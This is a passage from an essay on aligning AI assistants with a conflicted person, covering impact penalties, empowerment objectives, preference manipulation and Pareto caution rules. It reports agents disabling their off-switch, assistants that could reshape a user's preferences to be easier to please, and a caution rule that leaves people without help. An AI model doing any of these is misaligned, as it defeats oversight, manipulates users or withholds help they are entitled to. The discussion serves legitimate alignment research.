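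The agent's behaviour depended on how the penalty was defined. The full method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains matters because an agent that disables its off-switch gains ability compared with one that people have switched off, and when only losses were penalised, the agent did disable the switch. In another version, which compared the world with its starting state, the agent treated the moving pallet as a change to prevent.

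The off-switch result is especially relevant to divided people. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it expects the human to choose well. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it would change how well the agent could achieve almost every goal. That reason would still hold if Ruth had no single utility function, or even if she pressed the switch at random.

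However, these worlds were tiny, and the agents that planned with the full method had perfect models of them. A version that learned its behaviour from experience disabled the off-switch at ordinary settings of λ. The method also measures only what the machine can achieve. In the house-sale example, the penalty was based on the assumption that losing the house would hamper the assistant. If losing it made the assistant's random goals neither easier nor harder to achieve, the penalty would be zero, and the assistant would sell. A change in her parents' trust is even less likely to affect the assistant's own abilities.

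Choosing λ is difficult too. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals and its adjusted reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the machine is running, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than guessing a fixed value, but somebody has to say which outcomes are undesirable, and Ruth's subsystems may disagree. With a limit of 1 per cent, an assistant that took a thousand actions a year could still cause ten bad outcomes, and selling the house could be one of them.

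### Keeping a person's options open

It might be better to protect Ruth's abilities directly. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that a robot in an assistance game will take "empowering" actions even when it knows nothing about the human's preferences. It will expand what the human can do because that will probably help her get whatever she wants.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this the machine's whole purpose. Their machine forms no beliefs about what anybody actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates, for each one, the probability C that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

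I = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over all the goals. Somebody who can reach any of four goals for certain has a power of log₂ 4 = 2. If she had only an even chance of reaching each, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power would be 0. The square therefore favours a few dependable options over many doubtful ones. (Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1 but argue that 2 is a natural choice.) When the machine serves several people, the objective gives extra importance to those with the least power.

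This approach suits Ruth because the machine doesn't have to weigh her subsystems or decide which one represents her. It does need a model of how she, with her weaknesses, would behave if she had a given goal. Heitzig and Potham present a theory and leave experiments to a companion paper. Their hypothesis that a machine can be both safe and useful without knowing people's goals is still to be tested.

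*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a 2025 paper, is closer to practice. It describes training a language model to help people write, mainly computer code, without inferring their goals. The assistant completes text for as long as the continuation is predictable, then stops, so the person avoids routine typing but still makes the choices that matter. An assistant like this could help Ruth by filling in the parts of a job application that would be the same for any job.

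But in Ruth's evenings, predictability is a poor sign that nothing is at stake. At ten to eleven, her next tap is about as predictable as a closing bracket. An assistant that completed her predictable actions would play the next video automatically, removing the moment when she might have stopped.

### When fewer options are better

Ruth may also want to lose an option, as psychiatric patients do when they sign a self-binding directive. A machine that only counted options would never help her do so.

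Heitzig and Potham's measure does better, because it asks which goals Ruth would actually reach. Suppose that without a lock she has a 30 per cent chance of getting to sleep on time if that is her goal, and is certain to succeed if her goal is to watch videos. Suppose also that a lock would raise her chance of sleeping on time to 90 per cent and cut her chance of watching to 20 per cent. The two goals contribute these amounts to the sum:

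| | Sleep on time | Watch videos | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 0.3 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Lock that Ruth can choose at nine | 0.9 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Lock that the assistant imposes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |

The assistant should therefore offer Ruth a lock but not impose one, which seems right. But at ten to eleven, after choosing the lock, she asks the assistant to open it. Opening it would raise the contribution from 0.85 to 1.09, so a machine that considered only the present would open it, and Ruth would soon learn that the lock was useless. Heitzig and Potham count power over the long term and allow for people adapting to what the machine has done before, so their machine would have some reason to keep the lock shut. Whether it did so would depend on how much weight it gave to later evenings.

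The measure also gives equal weight to goals that no part of a person has. A full drinks cabinet adds to the number of goals that someone trying to stop drinking can attain. More options can also prolong a conflict. A deadline on the job abroad would force Ruth's subsystems to settle, but if an assistant persuaded the employer to keep the offer open indefinitely, she might stay undecided for years.

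Giving one party more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's influence over what happened next. A bystander was trying to reach goals in the same grid. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, compared with a reference assistant. The assistant's objective took no account of the bystander's influence and gave it no reason to harm the bystander. More capable assistants were not always worse, and the choice of objective made a large difference.

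The experiment involved separate agents, so it offers only an analogy for subsystems. Ruth's subsystems don't move around independently, and nobody has measured the influence of each. But they share one evening and one body, much as the agents shared limited space in the grid. If an assistant estimates what Ruth can do mostly from her evenings, when her love of videos controls her behavior, it may help that subsystem and make it harder for the others to affect what she does.

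### Ending the conflict by changing the person

The most efficient way to satisfy a divided person may be to end her conflict. Suppose a machine is designed to maximize the total of Ruth's ratings of her evenings. While she is conflicted, she rates every evening at 5, because some part of her is always disappointed. The machine could spend ten evenings persuading her that sleep doesn't matter. She would rate those evenings at only 3, but every later evening at 9. From the sixteenth evening onwards, her total would be higher than if the machine had left her conflicted. The machine could do equally well by destroying her interest in videos, so it would probably work on whichever subsystem was easier to weaken.

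Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive in a model where the human's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. A machine that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two theories and comes out ahead from the third onward. For a simple class of such cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a machine that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged one.

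A machine that plans less far ahead isn't reliably safer. It has less time to benefit from changing somebody, but it also ignores later drawbacks. Clickbait, for example, gets a user's attention now but loses their trust later, so a short-sighted recommender has more reason to show it.

Carroll and colleagues start with people whose preferences change over time. A machine may need to do even less to influence a divided person. Bob had to acquire a new preference, but Ruth already has a subsystem that wants the videos, so the machine only has to help that subsystem prevail.

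### Bans, consent and original preferences

Carroll and colleagues test one way of forbidding a machine to influence people's preferences, which is to require that Ruth's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the machine can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. The rule would also prevent a therapist's chatbot from helping a patient to change, even if the patient wanted that help. And if Ruth's video app would otherwise have shaped her preferences, leaving them to that influence would not be neutral.

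A machine that judges everything by a person's original preferences seems to have no incentive to change them. But it may also resist changes that the person makes for good reasons. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to revive his interest if he ever lost it. A therapy chatbot might also encourage unhealthy thought patterns that a patient endorsed at the start.

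Serving a person's original preferences can even give the machine a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. A machine that served this original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it. The same could happen to Ruth if her ambition was dominant when the machine learned what she wanted. She also has no obvious original preferences, since the machine would learn different ones at nine and at ten to eleven.

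Consent looks more promising. Ruth might agree to let her assistant weaken her taste for videos, as people sometimes see a hypnotist to stop smoking. But approval after the change is a poor safeguard, since the change itself can produce it. Approval in advance is better, though it still depends on which part of Ruth answers and how the machine asks. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. An assistant that chose when to ask and how to word the question could probably get Ruth's consent to either change.

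*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a machine should follow a change in somebody's moral preferences if it came from careful thought, and may ignore some other changes. It suggests weighting a person's judgments differently when the change is legitimate, and using noise-tolerant methods when their answers merely fluctuate. This requires the machine to understand why a preference changed. Neither remedy fits Ruth's case well. Her preference changes every evening and changes back by morning, so it is too regular to be noise, and she hasn't thought her way to a new view.

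Carroll and colleagues also point out that we cannot tell from the mathematics which changes are legitimate. If we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which he hates at first and then comes to love, the influence may seem kind.

The remedies still have some use in combination. An assistant could tell Ruth how it was trying to influence her, ask her at several times, make only gradual changes and let her reverse them. It could also leave her conflict alone unless she asked for help. These measures wouldn't guarantee that the influence was legitimate, but they would stop the assistant from quietly settling the conflict to make Ruth easier to please.

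### Help that slowly weakens people

A machine could harm people without manipulating them. Russell worries that people could become "a race of lotus eaters", growing feebler as machines take over running civilisation. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people have come to depend on a machine for everything. Russell thinks well-designed machines might detect this danger and withhold help, so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, so people might build machines that help a little more than they should.

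A divided person is especially exposed to this, because a part of her that wants an easier evening can win every time without the rest of her agreeing to the result. Suppose Ruth's assistant offers to write her weekly letter to her parents. Each time she accepts, she saves effort worth 1 to her now but becomes slightly more distant from them, a loss of 0.02 a week for the next hundred weeks, or 2 in total. If she discounts that future loss by Ainslie's curve, with k at 1 per week, it feels like only 0.08. So she accepts every week, even though she loses more than she gains each time.

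Asking for Ruth's approval doesn't help, because she would give it. Attainable utility preservation may not help much either, because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A single letter would incur a tiny penalty but earn its full reward. A floor might catch the problem eventually, but perhaps only when Ruth and her parents had little left to say to each other.

The assistant could instead raise the accumulated effect with her at a calm moment. It might point out that she hasn't written a letter herself since March and ask whether she wants it to keep writing them for her. It could also offer to suggest topics and leave the writing to her. If she still prefers to have the letters written, the case for refusing is weak. People have given up many skills without regret, such as washing clothes by hand, and few became feeble as a result. Russell offers no data on how often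 help makes people feeble, so his worry is better read as a warning about what could happen than as a forecast.

### When caution means doing nothing

A machine could protect all of Ruth's subsystems by acting only when none of them would be worse off. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, called ParetoUD. A policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. The machine then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from the acceptable ones.

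This is the only one of the eight objectives they compare that never leaves any version of the person worse off than if the machine had done nothing. But the machine may do very little. If Ruth is in her present job, the assistant could get her a pay rise that all three subsystems welcome, but comfort would block a move abroad or to the family firm, just as it would on Wentworth's committee. In Bob's case, the rule allows no action. Kanwal and Tran expect it would often recommend inaction in real life too.

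The machine would help Ruth even less as it learned about more of her subsystems. If each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, three would all accept it 73 per cent of the time, but twenty would all accept it only 12 per cent of the time.

Inaction also affects the outcome. When the employer abroad needs an answer by Friday, not replying has the same result as choosing comfort. If her father suddenly needs care, an assistant that waits for every subsystem to agree on a plan may leave him without care. Doing nothing is safe only when the situation would stay tolerable without help, and the rule includes no check for that.

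A designer can relax the rule by requiring unanimity only when the stakes are high and the effects permanent. Because Ruth could come home afterwards, the assistant could then arrange for her to spend two weeks working abroad even if her comfort subsystem objected. It would still need every subsystem's agreement to sell her flat. The relaxed rule brings back some judgment about which losses matter, but far less than the machine would need to choose the best life for her.

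Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that such compromises can work, since people often help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. The comparison is encouraging for an assistant about as powerful as a good friend. If a friend misjudges Ruth and gives her bad advice, she can ignore it, ask somebody else or stop answering the phone. She could find the same misjudgment much harder to escape if it came from a machine that controlled her money, her messages and what she saw each evening.
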